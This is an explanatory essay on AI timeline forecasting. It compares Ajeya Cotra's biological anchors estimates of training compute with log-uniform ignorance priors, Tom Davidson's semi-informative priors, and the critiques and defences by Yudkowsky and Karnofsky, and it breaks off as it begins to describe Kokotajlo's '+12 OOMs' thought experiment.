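# Biological compute anchors compared with an ignorance prior in AI forecasting

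## The forecast and the objection to its range

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually called the biological anchors report or Bio Anchors, forecast when AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecast rests on guesses at how much computation it would take to train such an AI, and those guesses span about twenty orders of magnitude. Critics object that a range so wide can fit almost any arrival date, and that a reader would learn as much by spreading probability evenly over it.

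Cotra wrote the 169-page report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supplied much of the money for work on AI risk. Scott Alexander (2022) noted in *Biological Anchors* that the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in grants. Cotra released it as a draft and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the LessWrong forum post announcing it, that the numbers were very much in flux and might contain errors.

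Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which she defined as AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The definition concerns impact, so a system can qualify without resembling a human mind. As a rough gauge, she used a tenfold rise in the growth rate of the world economy, from about 3% a year to about 30%.

### Training compute

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about the same amount and cost roughly a million dollars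 to train.

For numbers this large, the exponent matters far more than the digits in front of it. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^43 is twenty orders of magnitude larger than 10^23, or a hundred billion billion times as large.

Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, here 2020. A training run of 10^26 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 amounts to 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Cotra's anchors are all estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI if researchers had only the architectures and algorithms of 2020, plus a few years to work on the problem.

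### The six anchors

An anchor is a biological quantity used to estimate how much computation is needed to train transformative AI. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) developed six anchors. She turned each into a probability distribution over FLOP, then weighted each distribution by her probability that it described the smallest training run that would work.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation that one brain does while a person grows up. Cotra took a brain to perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, and allowed a billion seconds, about 32 years, from infancy to peak productivity:

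10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The raw figure of 10^24 FLOP is only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar. Cotra did not believe it, because AlphaStar had needed about 10,000 human lifetimes of play and still had no transformative effect. Evolution may also have given babies useful expectations from birth. She therefore raised the median by three orders of magnitude to 10^27 FLOP, an adjustment she called somewhat arbitrary. The multiplier has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with a longer tail toward higher values.

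Three more anchors treat the brain as a guide to the size of the model and then ask how much data a model of that size would need. The formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation the model does per subjective second (a second of experience at human speed), H is the horizon in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points. Cotra centred F on 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, and P on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. She took a typical value of 0.8 for α, so that doubling the parameters raises the data requirement by about 74%. Model size therefore enters the formula twice, once through F and once through P. Cotra allowed about three orders of magnitude of error in size on either side, and an error of three orders in size moves the total by more than five.

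H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. It measures how much experience the model needs before it gets one useful piece of feedback. Predicting the next word of a text gives feedback about once a second. Learning new trades as quickly as people do might require trials that last months, because evolution tested that ability over whole generations. But human supervisors can reward promising intermediate steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Cotra considered everything from one second to 32 years plausible and divided this range into three parts of three orders of magnitude each: short (up to 17 minutes), medium (up to about 12 days) and long. (Her text gives 8.8 hours as the lower limit of the long part, apparently a slip for a million seconds.) The median compute estimates for the three parts are 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP, respectively.

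The evidence constrained H only loosely. In one of her own illustrations, a fraction q of the training data serves the shortest-horizon skills, the same fraction of what remains serves the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody had measured q, and moving between those two values changes the final estimate by five orders of magnitude.

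The genome anchor keeps the brain's computation per second but replaces the parameter count with the information in human DNA, about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Evolution searched among compact genomes that encode large brains, and researchers might manage a similarly compact search. The model would have about 400,000 times fewer parameters than in the neural network anchors, and with α at 0.8 it would need about 30,000 times less data. The horizon runs from one to 32 years, and the median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. If the anchor were right, a model that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as a person should have cost a little over two million dollars to train, and she counted it as evidence against the anchor that nobody had produced one.

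For the evolution anchor she counted the work of all animal brains since the first neurons. Animals with nervous systems go back some 600 million years, or about 10^16 seconds. For the population she used nematodes, tiny worms with a few thousand synapses, of which perhaps 10^21 are alive at any time, each performing about 10^4 FLOP per second:

10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^25 FLOP per second

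10^25 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Today's seven billion humans would add about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, less than the worms, and humans did not exist for nearly all of that time. The distribution again has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, on top of the uncertainty in the count itself. This time the longer tail is on the low side, because engineers might well improve on natural selection.

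Cotra then trimmed the low end of every distribution. She reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP had been enough, some company would already have built such a system, or at least made a great deal of money while working towards it. She set the probability below 10^23 to zero and reduced the probability between 10^23 and 10^27, by less towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, raising its median to 10^28, and about 10% of the short-horizon distribution. The other distributions hardly changed.

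| Anchor | What Cotra counted | Median (FLOP) | Main sources of spread | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain's computation over 32 years | 10^28 | Multiplier on the raw count, standard deviation 5 orders | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's computation per second | 10^31 | Model size; horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Bytes in human DNA, with the brain's computation per second | 3 × 10^33 | Parameter count, 3 orders either way; horizon of 1 to 32 years | 10% |
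| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's computation per second | 3 × 10^34 | Model size; horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's computation per second | 10^38 | Model size; horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | Worm numbers and activity; multiplier, standard deviation 5 orders | 10% |
| No anchor is enough | Nothing | Above the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

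Cotra acknowledged that the weights are judgements. She began with two cumulative probabilities, a 90% chance that the evolution anchor or one requiring less compute would suffice, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute would. She thought a 25% chance that no anchor would suffice was defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. She wrote that how to divide the 80% among the lower-compute anchors was more debatable and would depend on intuitions that differ from person to person.

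### From the mixture to a date

To turn the anchored distribution, the weighted mixture of all these distributions, into a forecast of dates, Cotra forecast how cheap computation would become, how much anyone would pay for a single training run, and how fast better algorithms would lower the requirement. These forecasts give a rising curve of affordable effective compute, and the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the mixture that lies below the curve in that year. If the curve has reached 10^31 FLOP, half of the short-horizon distribution lies below it, which contributes ten percentage points, and every other anchor adds whatever part of its own distribution lies below 10^31 FLOP. The 10% for "no anchor is enough" is never added, because Cotra assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century. The result was about 10% by 2031, 50% by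 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100.

The model estimates the chance that someone could afford the training run, not the chance that someone has carried it out. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a write-up from a 2022 forecasting tournament, reports the model's output for 2050 as about 46% and Cotra's own median for the arrival of transformative AI as 2050. She therefore judged that the reasons for expecting it earlier than the model's date and the reasons for expecting it later roughly cancelled. Alexander's 2026 review found that the growth rates assumed in the model were too slow, especially for algorithms.

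### An even spread over the same range

The rival forecast uses almost no biology. It is a log-uniform prior from 10^23 to 10^43 FLOP, which gives each of the twenty orders of magnitude the same probability, 5%. A uniform prior over FLOP itself would put 90% of the probability in the top order of magnitude, so it would not represent ignorance. The upper limit of 10^43 is the round figure commonly used in the debate, two orders of magnitude above Cotra's median for evolution.

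Cotra's medians look rather evenly spaced when compared with this prior. From the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor, their exponents are roughly 28, 31, 33.5, 34.5, 38 and 41. No gap is wider than three and a half orders of magnitude, and each distribution is several orders wide. Part of the mixture is also even by construction, because Cotra used a log-uniform distribution within each of the three horizon categories. Only the weights of 20%, 30% and 15% distinguish her view of the horizon from an even spread over nine orders of magnitude. An even split of the same 65% would have given each category just under 22%, so her weights differ from it by at most about eight percentage points.

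Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, attacked the whole method in a 2021 essay whose title calls it "the trick that never works". *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) restates the complaint in terms of Fermi estimation, which means estimating an unknown quantity by multiplying rough guesses at its factors. If each of five guesses is off by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly offset one another and the product is typically off by a factor of four or five, which is tolerable. But a single guess that isn't at least roughly tied to something real spoils the product. Averaging over several anchors does not help if the process that generated them was unsound, and the 2026 piece treats the nematode count as a sign that it was.

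Alexander had defended the forecast by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out, since the estimates barely change if only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days is kept. The essay compares this to an imaginary economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, with the second coming at one end of the error bars and an alien landing at the other. A prime minister would not be reassured to hear that the two cancel out. One commenter on the essay recalled writing a market forecast in which reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The commenter decided not to publish a number and instead described the possible pathways and how to respond to each.

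The arguments about worms and economists would apply to a narrow forecast as much as to a wide one, so the objection contains two complaints that need separate answers. One is that the range is too wide. That depends on whether the anchored distribution puts usefully more probability on some orders of magnitude than the log-uniform prior's 5%, which can be calculated from the 2020 figures whether or not the anchors were sensible. The other is that the range can fit any arrival date, and so can't be falsified. That depends on whether anyone could observe something that would count against the anchors.

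How concentrated a forecast is and whether evidence could refute it are separate questions. The log-uniform prior spreads its probability evenly across the orders of magnitude within its limits, yet a transformative system trained on 10^20 FLOP of effective compute, which is outside those limits, would refute it. A forecaster could also put all the probability on a single order of magnitude and still avoid refutation by attributing each miss to a surprise in the algorithms. Cotra's 10% for "no anchor is enough" is relevant to both complaints because it takes a tenth of the probability out of the range and allows all six anchors to fail without contradicting the forecast.

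## What an ignorance prior over compute would be

A critic who calls the anchored distribution no better than ignorance needs a second distribution to compare it with. Spreading the probability evenly gives different distributions depending on the quantity it is spread over, so the critic also has to specify the quantity.

### Even over what?

The principle of indifference is the oldest rule for turning ignorance into probabilities. A person who knows no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them equal probability. For a die, that means one sixth for each face. For a continuous quantity, the answer depends on how the quantity is expressed. Suppose a person knows only that a 100-kilometre drive took between one and two hours. If they spread probability evenly over the time, the median is an hour and a half, which means a speed of 67 kilometres per hour. If they spread it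 evenly over the speed, which must lie between 50 and 100 kilometres per hour, the median is 75.

The disagreement is very large for training compute because the range is so wide. The table below shows the results of spreading the probability evenly over each of four quantities, with the limits kept at 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP.

| Quantity with an even spread | Median requirement (FLOP) | Probability below 10^24 | Probability above 10^42 |
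|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 5 × 10^42 | Almost 0 | 90% |
| Exponent of FLOP | 10^33 | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithm of the exponent | 10^31.4 | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Training runs that 10^43 FLOP would pay for | 2 × 10^23 | 90% | Almost 0 |

In the first row, 90% of the probability is above 10^42 FLOP because nine tenths of the numbers up to 10^43 are larger than 10^42. The last row has the opposite result. A stock of 10^43 FLOP is enough for one training run if the requirement is at the top of the range and for 10^20 runs if it is at the bottom. Someone who considers every number of runs equally likely puts 90% on more than 10^19 runs, and so on a requirement below 10^24 FLOP. Two people can therefore accept the same limits, claim the same ignorance and put nine tenths of their probability at opposite ends of the range.

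The medians in the two middle rows are closer together. An even spread over the exponent has its median at 33, halfway between 23 and 43. An even spread over the logarithm of the exponent has its median at the square root of 23 × 43, about 31.4, which lowers the median requirement by a factor of about 36. That difference is small on a scale of twenty orders of magnitude, but it is enough to move a forecast by years.

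### The case for equal orders of magnitude

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and later the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Prior Probabilities* (1968), gave a reason for preferring the second row, the log-uniform prior. If a person knows nothing about how large a quantity is, the choice of unit should not change the probabilities. Two equally ignorant people, one counting in FLOP and the other in millions of FLOP, should each give the same probability to the answer lying between 1 and 10 of their own units. Those ranges cover different amounts of compute, so for the two people to agree, any interval from a to b must have the same probability as the interval from c × a to c × b, whatever the factor c.

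Only one form of distribution satisfies this. If f(x) is the probability density at x FLOP, the condition becomes

c × f(c × x) = f(x)

and setting x to 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c. The density has to fall in proportion to 1/x. The probability between a and b is then proportional to the logarithm of b/a, so every order of magnitude gets the same share. An even spread over FLOP fails the test, since it gives each order of magnitude ten times the probability of the one below. The logarithm of the exponent fails too, and its median even depends on the unit. Counted in units of 10^15 FLOP, the exponents run from 8 to 28 instead of 23 to 43, and the median requirement drops from 10^31.4 to about 10^30 FLOP.

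A log-uniform prior also gives the same result whether one counts FLOP or training runs, because if a quantity is log-uniform, so are its reciprocal and any power of it. For the same reason, a log-uniform prior over the number of parameters agrees with one over compute, provided that compute is a power of the number of parameters.

Multiplying uncertain factors concentrates probability in the middle of the range. Suppose the compute requirement is the product of two unknown factors, such as model size and training length, and a person spreads probability evenly over ten orders of magnitude for each. The product covers twenty orders, but many combinations give a middling total and very few give an extreme one. The central ten orders therefore hold 75% of the probability, compared with 50% under an even spread, and the top order holds 0.5% instead of 5%. Cotra built her neural network anchors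 by multiplying uncertain factors in this way, so some of the concentration in her distribution would appear even if she had known nothing about the factors beyond their limits.

A log-uniform prior needs both a lower and an upper limit, because it gives every order of magnitude the same probability. Over infinitely many orders of magnitude, the total would be infinite if that probability were positive and zero if it were zero, so it could never be one. A lower limit of 10^23 is not enough, because infinitely many orders of magnitude remain above it.

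Being able to name two limits weakens the argument from scale invariance, because that argument assumes a person who knows nothing about the scale of the quantity, and someone who can name the limits knows a good deal about it. Within the limits, it still seems sensible to assign equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio when estimates go wrong by factors of ten or a thousand. But this is a reasonable choice, not a requirement of complete ignorance.

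The prior also depends heavily on its limits. Raising the upper limit from 10^43 to 10^53 FLOP cuts the probability of each order of magnitude from 5% to 3.3% and moves the median from 10^33 to 10^38 FLOP.

### Humbali and the appeal to maximum entropy

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) attacks Cotra's forecast in the form of a dialogue. An invented character called Humbali hopes to avoid the choice by asking for the most uncertain distribution available over the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people in all areas.

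Humbali's argument uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner than Open Philanthropy does, so he puts more probability on each of the coming years, and his distribution has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that because Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move some way towards maximum entropy, and so towards the later dates in Open Philanthropy's forecast.

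*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* replies that this argument proves too much. A forecaster could use an ignorance prior to put the median for AGI 50,000 years away, on the grounds that our species has gone at least that long without building AGI and so perhaps will take about as long again. This distribution has far more entropy than Open Philanthropy's, yet it implies a probability of about 99% that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that anyone who announced this would sound overconfident.

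The 99% is a round figure, but the argument does not depend on its exact value. An even spread over the next 100,000 years has the stated median and puts 1% on the first thousand years. Another rule assumes that a wait that has already lasted 50,000 years will probably last about as long again, and it puts about 2% on the first thousand years.

Humbali then retreats to claiming that a distribution over the next century with a median 30 years away is as uncertain as anyone could realistically be. In his view, a wider distribution would imply that AGI probably won't come within 30 years, and a narrower one that it probably will. He thus treats his own forecast as the neutral starting point and expects everyone who doubts their own view to move towards it. Yudkowsky added that Open Philanthropy had not argued like this, and that he had in mind someone he had met who was puzzled that Yudkowsky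 did not shift his views towards the foundation's.

The counterexample succeeds because every distribution implies confidence in some claim. Spreading probability over more years lowers the probability of each year, including the near ones, and so implies the substantial claim that AGI will not come soon. There is also no most uncertain distribution, because an even spread over a million years has more entropy than one over a thousand, and there is always a longer period.

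Fixing the limits removes that difficulty, but the prior still depends on the choice of quantity. Between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, maximizing entropy over FLOP gives a uniform distribution, which puts 90% of the probability in the top order of magnitude, while maximizing entropy over the exponent gives the log-uniform prior. Jaynes, a leading advocate of maximum entropy, used invariance arguments to choose the quantity before maximizing entropy.

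Yudkowsky was criticizing people who defend the 2050 forecast as the humble default, but his reasoning also applies to some of the forecast's critics. If "more uncertain" doesn't specify a single distribution, neither does "no better than ignorance". Critics make a definite, checkable claim if they mean the log-uniform prior between two stated limits, but not if they mean uncertainty in general.

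### Davidson's prior from failed trials

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), by Cotra's Open Philanthropy colleague Tom Davidson, is the most thorough attempt to forecast AGI from very little information about AI. Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop usually taken as the start of the field. Each year this person learns how much time, research and compute have gone into AI, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

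Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures from 1956 to 2020, the chance for the next year is 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

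He rejected the answer for two reasons. First, the rule gives a 50% chance that the founders of the field would have succeeded in their first year, and a 91% chance that they would have done so within ten. Second, its results depend on the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. The 100-kilometre drive raised the same problem. A person who considers every value of the yearly chance equally likely cannot also consider every value of the monthly chance equally likely. Jeffreys's ignorance prior, also standard, does little better, giving an 82% chance for the first ten years.

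Davidson's repair was to let the forecaster choose the numbers that Laplace's rule fixes. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds becomes

1 / (N + n/v)

where 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, and v controls how much each failure counts. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson called v the number of virtual successes, as though the forecaster had already seen some successes before the trials began. A smaller v makes the chance fall faster. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, mostly because the updates they produce looked reasonable to him. The forecaster must also decide when the trials began and what counts as one.

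The result depends most on N. To choose it, Davidson compared AGI with other things people have tried to achieve. He listed eleven successes of ambitious research, which took a median of 75 years. Read cautiously, that record suggested a 25% chance of AGI within a century, or an N of about 300. The rarity of inventions that transform work and society suggested an N of at least 130. Researchers resolve about one in 170 well-known mathematical conjectures each year, which suggested a similar N. He considered these arguments fairly weak and accepted any N from 100 to 1,000. With N at 300 and v at 1, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

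That figure comes from treating each calendar year as a trial. Davidson also did the calculation with each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI as a trial. The field was growing faster than most, so more trials would fit into the years to 2036, which raised the figure to 8%. Using 1% increases in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system raised it to about 15%.

For his central estimate, Davidson gave each of these three approaches a weight of 30% and left 10% for AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had given AGI by 2020 the highest probability. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. Each end of the range combines several choices that push the same way. Defensible inputs can therefore change the forecast more than tenfold, even though it deliberately leaves out nearly everything known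 about AI. Davidson said he had set the weights by intuition.

The method also ignores most of the relevant evidence. It updates only on whether AGI has arrived, so a year of rapid progress and a year of stagnation count as the same failure if the inputs grew equally. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 would drop to 4.6%. Part of that drop reflects the shorter time left.

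### Where the biology comes back in

The objection needs a prior over compute with no biology in it, and Davidson's compute-based trials are one candidate. He counted percentage increases in compute as trials, which treats equal ratios alike, as the log-uniform prior does. If he had counted each additional FLOP as a trial, with v set to 1, about 80% of the probability would have fallen within two orders of magnitude. He also had to decide where the trials begin and how hard to expect AGI to be.

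He did this in four ways. The first percentage in the table applies if the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 million, and the second if it costs $100 billion.

| Version | Where the trials or range begin | What sets the difficulty | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research comparison | Compute that $1 bought in 1956 | Estimated value of extra compute relative to extra research | 7% and 13% |
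| Lifetime | Compute that $1 bought in 1956 | 50% chance of success by 10^24 FLOP | 9% and 16% |
| Evolution | 10^21 FLOP | 50% chance of success by 10^41 FLOP | 13% and 22% |
| Log-uniform | 10^21 FLOP | 80% spread evenly up to 10^41 FLOP, 20% above | 15% and 29% |

Of the four versions, only the research comparison uses no biological figures. Its starting point of one dollar is arbitrary, but starting from $100 would raise the answer by only about two percentage points. In the other three, 10^24 and 10^41 are the raw counts behind Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors, and 10^21 is the computation a brain does in two weeks, on the reasoning that developers would need to run a brain-sized system for at least that long to debug it.

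The evolution version gives a higher probability than the lifetime version, even though it assumes a far larger compute requirement, because its trials start at a higher level of compute. The lifetime version counts every increase in compute since 1956 as a failure, and before counting those failures it put the probability of AGI by 2020 at nearly one half. In the evolution version, the trials begin at 10^21 FLOP, and GPT-3 had used only about 300 times that amount, so there were few failures to count. Borrowing the brain figure as a starting point therefore makes a large difference to the answer before the forecaster chooses anything else.

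Davidson acknowledged that these versions depart from the spirit of the exercise, which was meant to exclude estimates of the compute AGI needs. He kept them because their results were broadly similar to those of the others. The central estimate puts 30% of its weight on compute, and the lifetime and evolution versions receive 25 of those 30 percentage points. Moving the 25 points to the research comparison would lower a simple weighted average from about 8% to between 6% and 7%, so the central figure does not depend heavily on these two versions.

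The estimate at the top of his range depends on biological figures, unlike the 1% estimate at the bottom. In the top estimate, the trials that count years and research begin in 2000, because that is roughly when a computer as fast as a brain first became affordable. Those versions and the lifetime and evolution versions, which also use a biological figure, together get 80% of the weight.

Davidson's log-uniform prior is very similar to the ignorance prior compared here with Cotra's forecast. Both cover twenty orders of magnitude, but Davidson's range sits two orders lower than the other's, which runs from 10^23 to 10^43 FLOP. Davidson needed a log-uniform prior because his main method cannot handle an upper limit. That method always leaves a long tail of very large requirements, and the only way to shrink the tail is to put more probability near the start. If AGI needs at least 10^20 FLOP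 and the forecaster is 90% sure that 10^40 is enough, the method puts more than half of the probability below 10^23. If the forecaster is 95% sure instead, more than half lies below 10^21. Davidson therefore recommended the log-uniform prior to anyone who believes in an upper limit.

Although both kinds of prior are meant to express ignorance, failure also changes their forecasts for the next step in opposite directions. Under a log-uniform prior over twenty orders of magnitude, with nothing set aside above the range, the first order has a 5% chance of containing the requirement. If the first ten orders turn out not to be enough, the next has a 10% chance, because the same total probability now covers half as many orders. In Davidson's evolution version, the chance also starts at about 5% but drops to about 3% after ten orders of failure. The difference comes from the upper limit, because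 a forecaster who is sure that the requirement lies below a ceiling must think success at the next step more likely as the ceiling gets closer.

### What a fair comparison requires

Davidson came to distrust priors based on simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy, and recommended building priors from comparable cases wherever possible. That is good advice for someone who wants a forecast to act on. But the log-uniform prior can still be used as a benchmark to measure how much Cotra's anchors add, even if nobody believes it, as long as the critic fixes it in advance and does not pick whichever version makes the anchors look worst.

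Both distributions must also describe the same quantity. Cotra estimated the effective compute needed for transformative AI. Davidson forecast AGI and counted physical operations, without allowing for algorithmic improvements after 2020. His percentages therefore cannot be compared directly with hers, but his log-uniform prior is a suitable alternative once its limits and quantity match hers. The same conversion from compute to dates must then apply to both.

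Both distributions should also use the same non-biological evidence. If the log-uniform prior includes Cotra's 10% allowance for "no anchor is enough", each order of magnitude between 10^23 and 10^43 has a probability of 4.5% instead of 5%. Someone who had never heard of the anchors could also reduce the probability below 10^27 FLOP, as she does. If only Cotra's distribution includes this reduction, the comparison credits the biological anchors with something she learned from the AI industry.

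The limits are the hardest part to make fair. If the two distributions have different limits, readers can mistake that difference for a difference in evidence. If they have the same limits and the upper one comes from evolution, the supposedly ignorant prior already contains one of the anchors. A close match between the distributions would then show that the other anchors add little within the range, but not how much the biology contributed by setting the range.

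## Whether the upper and lower limits carry the information

Some defenders of the 2020 forecast accept that its anchors are spread widely. They value the anchors as limits on when transformative AI could plausibly arrive rather than as best guesses.

### Karnofsky's bounds

Holden Karnofsky set out this reading in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* while he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. Cotra's model works as if developers will train one large system on the hardest tasks by brute-force trial and error. Karnofsky thought it more likely that narrow systems would spread through the economy, attracting money and data, until some combination of them automated enough of science. The model also treats computation as the only serious obstacle, although suitable training data might be harder to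 get. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Bio Anchors leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, so Karnofsky did not think it could identify the most likely year.

He thought it could still show which probabilities are hard to defend.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's own probability | Lowest he found defensible | Highest he found defensible |
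|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% | 90% |

The figures for 2060 rest on Cotra's projection that by then someone could afford roughly the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing, with models ten times the size of a brain and tasks that take enormous computation to attempt even once. Researchers would also have had forty years to improve algorithms and collect data. By 2100, a project could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. For 2036, every scenario Karnofsky could picture needed several uncertain things to go right. If training requires long tasks, there would not be enough compute by then.

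His percentages come from his sense of surprise. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that into 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a claim carries a burden of proof.

Karnofsky's bands are wide enough to include the probabilities given by the log-uniform prior. With a tenth of the probability set aside for "no anchor is enough", that prior puts about 68% below 10^38 FLOP, the median of Cotra's long-horizon anchor, and 81% below 10^41 FLOP, the evolution anchor. If those amounts become affordable by about 2060 and 2100, as Karnofsky expected, both results fall inside his bands. A forecaster who knew only the two limits and the future price of compute would therefore have made a forecast that fit them. Defending the anchors as bounds thus means accepting part of the critics' case, because that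 defence depends little on the anchors in the middle.

The lower limit also depends little on biology, since it comes from the training runs of 2020. The biological information is mostly in the upper limit, and how useful it is depends on what a reader already believed. Someone who assumed that AI would take centuries learns a lot from a credible upper limit. Karnofsky later wrote that the anchors gave people who already expected AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

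### Guessing between two limits

In the comments under Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky, several forum users argued about whether such a remote upper limit helps to forecast the next few years. A sceptic asked what important claim anyone could base on 10^43 FLOP. Even a Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical shell of computers that captures the Sun's entire output, would need about three months to perform that many operations. The sceptic doubted that any reader was seriously wondering whether AGI would come before or after such a machine.

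Another commenter answered with a thought experiment. Suppose all governments ban training runs more than ten times larger than the largest so far, and somebody then proves that a run a hundred times larger would produce human-level AI. Nobody will carry out that run, but people should still expect human-level AI sooner than they did before the proof, because if a hundredfold increase is enough, a tenfold increase may well be enough after some years of research.

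The sceptic thought the argument depended mostly on the factor being small. Programmers often find ways to make an algorithm ten times faster, but reducing the compute by twenty orders of magnitude almost always requires a different kind of algorithm. The compute needed by the old algorithm is then no guide to how much the new one needs. The sceptic asked whether anything in the argument would change if Cotra had put brute-force evolution at 10^60 FLOP instead of 10^43.

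A defender of the limit replied that it would. A typical order of magnitude gets 5% of the probability if about twenty orders separate current training runs from the ceiling, and 2.5% if about forty do. (The exact distance from 10^23 to 10^60 is 37 orders, which gives 2.7%.) The sceptic asked whether the defender would reason this way about any algorithm, so that if a known method needs Y times too much computation, there is a 50% chance that some method needs only √Y times too much. The defender accepted this as a first guess, by which 10^33 FLOP has a 50% chance of being enough if 10^43 is enough and 10^23 is not.

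This surprised the sceptic, who pointed out that it implied a 20% chance of AGI with four more orders of magnitude of compute, even though brute-force evolution is hopeless with so little. Scaled-up neural networks might succeed at that level, the sceptic said, but the upper limit is based on evolution and does not apply to them. They could stop improving and never reach AGI at any size. The defender thought 20% was reasonable for someone weighing only this consideration, and better than most communities' estimates. In the defender's experience with standard algorithmic problems, reductions such as 10^40 to 10^30 were routine, and the running time of one method was often a useful guide to that of a very different one.

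The two sides disagree partly because they were estimating different things. The sceptic is right that the compute evolution used sets no limit on what neural networks need. But the forecast concerns the working method that needs the least compute, which cannot need more than any other working method. If rerunning evolution would work, the compute it would take is therefore an upper limit, even if nobody ever reruns it. This does not imply that probability is spread evenly below that limit.

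A problem with a known answer shows the difference. Mathematicians compute both the determinant and the permanent from a square grid of numbers. For a 20 by 20 grid, each is defined as the sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 products of twenty entries, except that the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Suppose a person knows only the brute-force method, and also knows that any method must look at all 400 entries.

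| | Determinant | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 400 operations | 400 operations |
| Upper limit, from brute force | 5 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^19 |
| Median of a log-uniform prior | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| A much faster known method | About 5,000 | About 4 × 10^7 |

The faster methods are Gaussian elimination for the determinant and Ryser's formula for the permanent. Both require an amount of compute within the limits, so the brute-force figure was a valid ceiling, but it was a poor guide to where the answer lay. The log-uniform median is about 26 million times too high for the determinant and more than 3,000 times too high for the permanent. Brute force also requires the same compute for both, although the compute required by the faster methods differs by a factor of about 8,000.

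The square-root guess works better elsewhere. To find a prime factor near 10^40, trial division may need up to 10^40 divisions, while a method called Pollard's rho takes about 10^20 steps, and later methods are much faster still. These problems are well studied, whereas Cotra allowed only a few years of work on 2020 algorithms, so smaller speedups would not be surprising in her case. These examples suggest that someone who knows only how much computation brute force would take should be less confident in the midpoint than in the upper limit, though they cannot settle how probability should be spread for AI.

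The defender was not fully committed to the log-uniform prior either. For ranges whose exponents themselves run from 2^10 to 2^100, the defender preferred a median exponent near 2^50, whereas the log-uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over the exponent, gives 2^99. The defender also thought that an unknown number was more likely to lie between 10^11 and 10^16 than between 10^26 and 10^31. Both remarks favour an even spread over the logarithm of the exponent over the log-uniform prior.

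### A trillion times more compute

A lower ceiling would make the guess matter more. Daniel Kokotajlo proposed one in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, where OOM stands for order of magnitude. He imagined every computer becoming a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, and asked what people would have built by the end of 2020. Projects that used 10^23 FLOP in the real world could have used 10^35.

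Kokotajlo described five projects:

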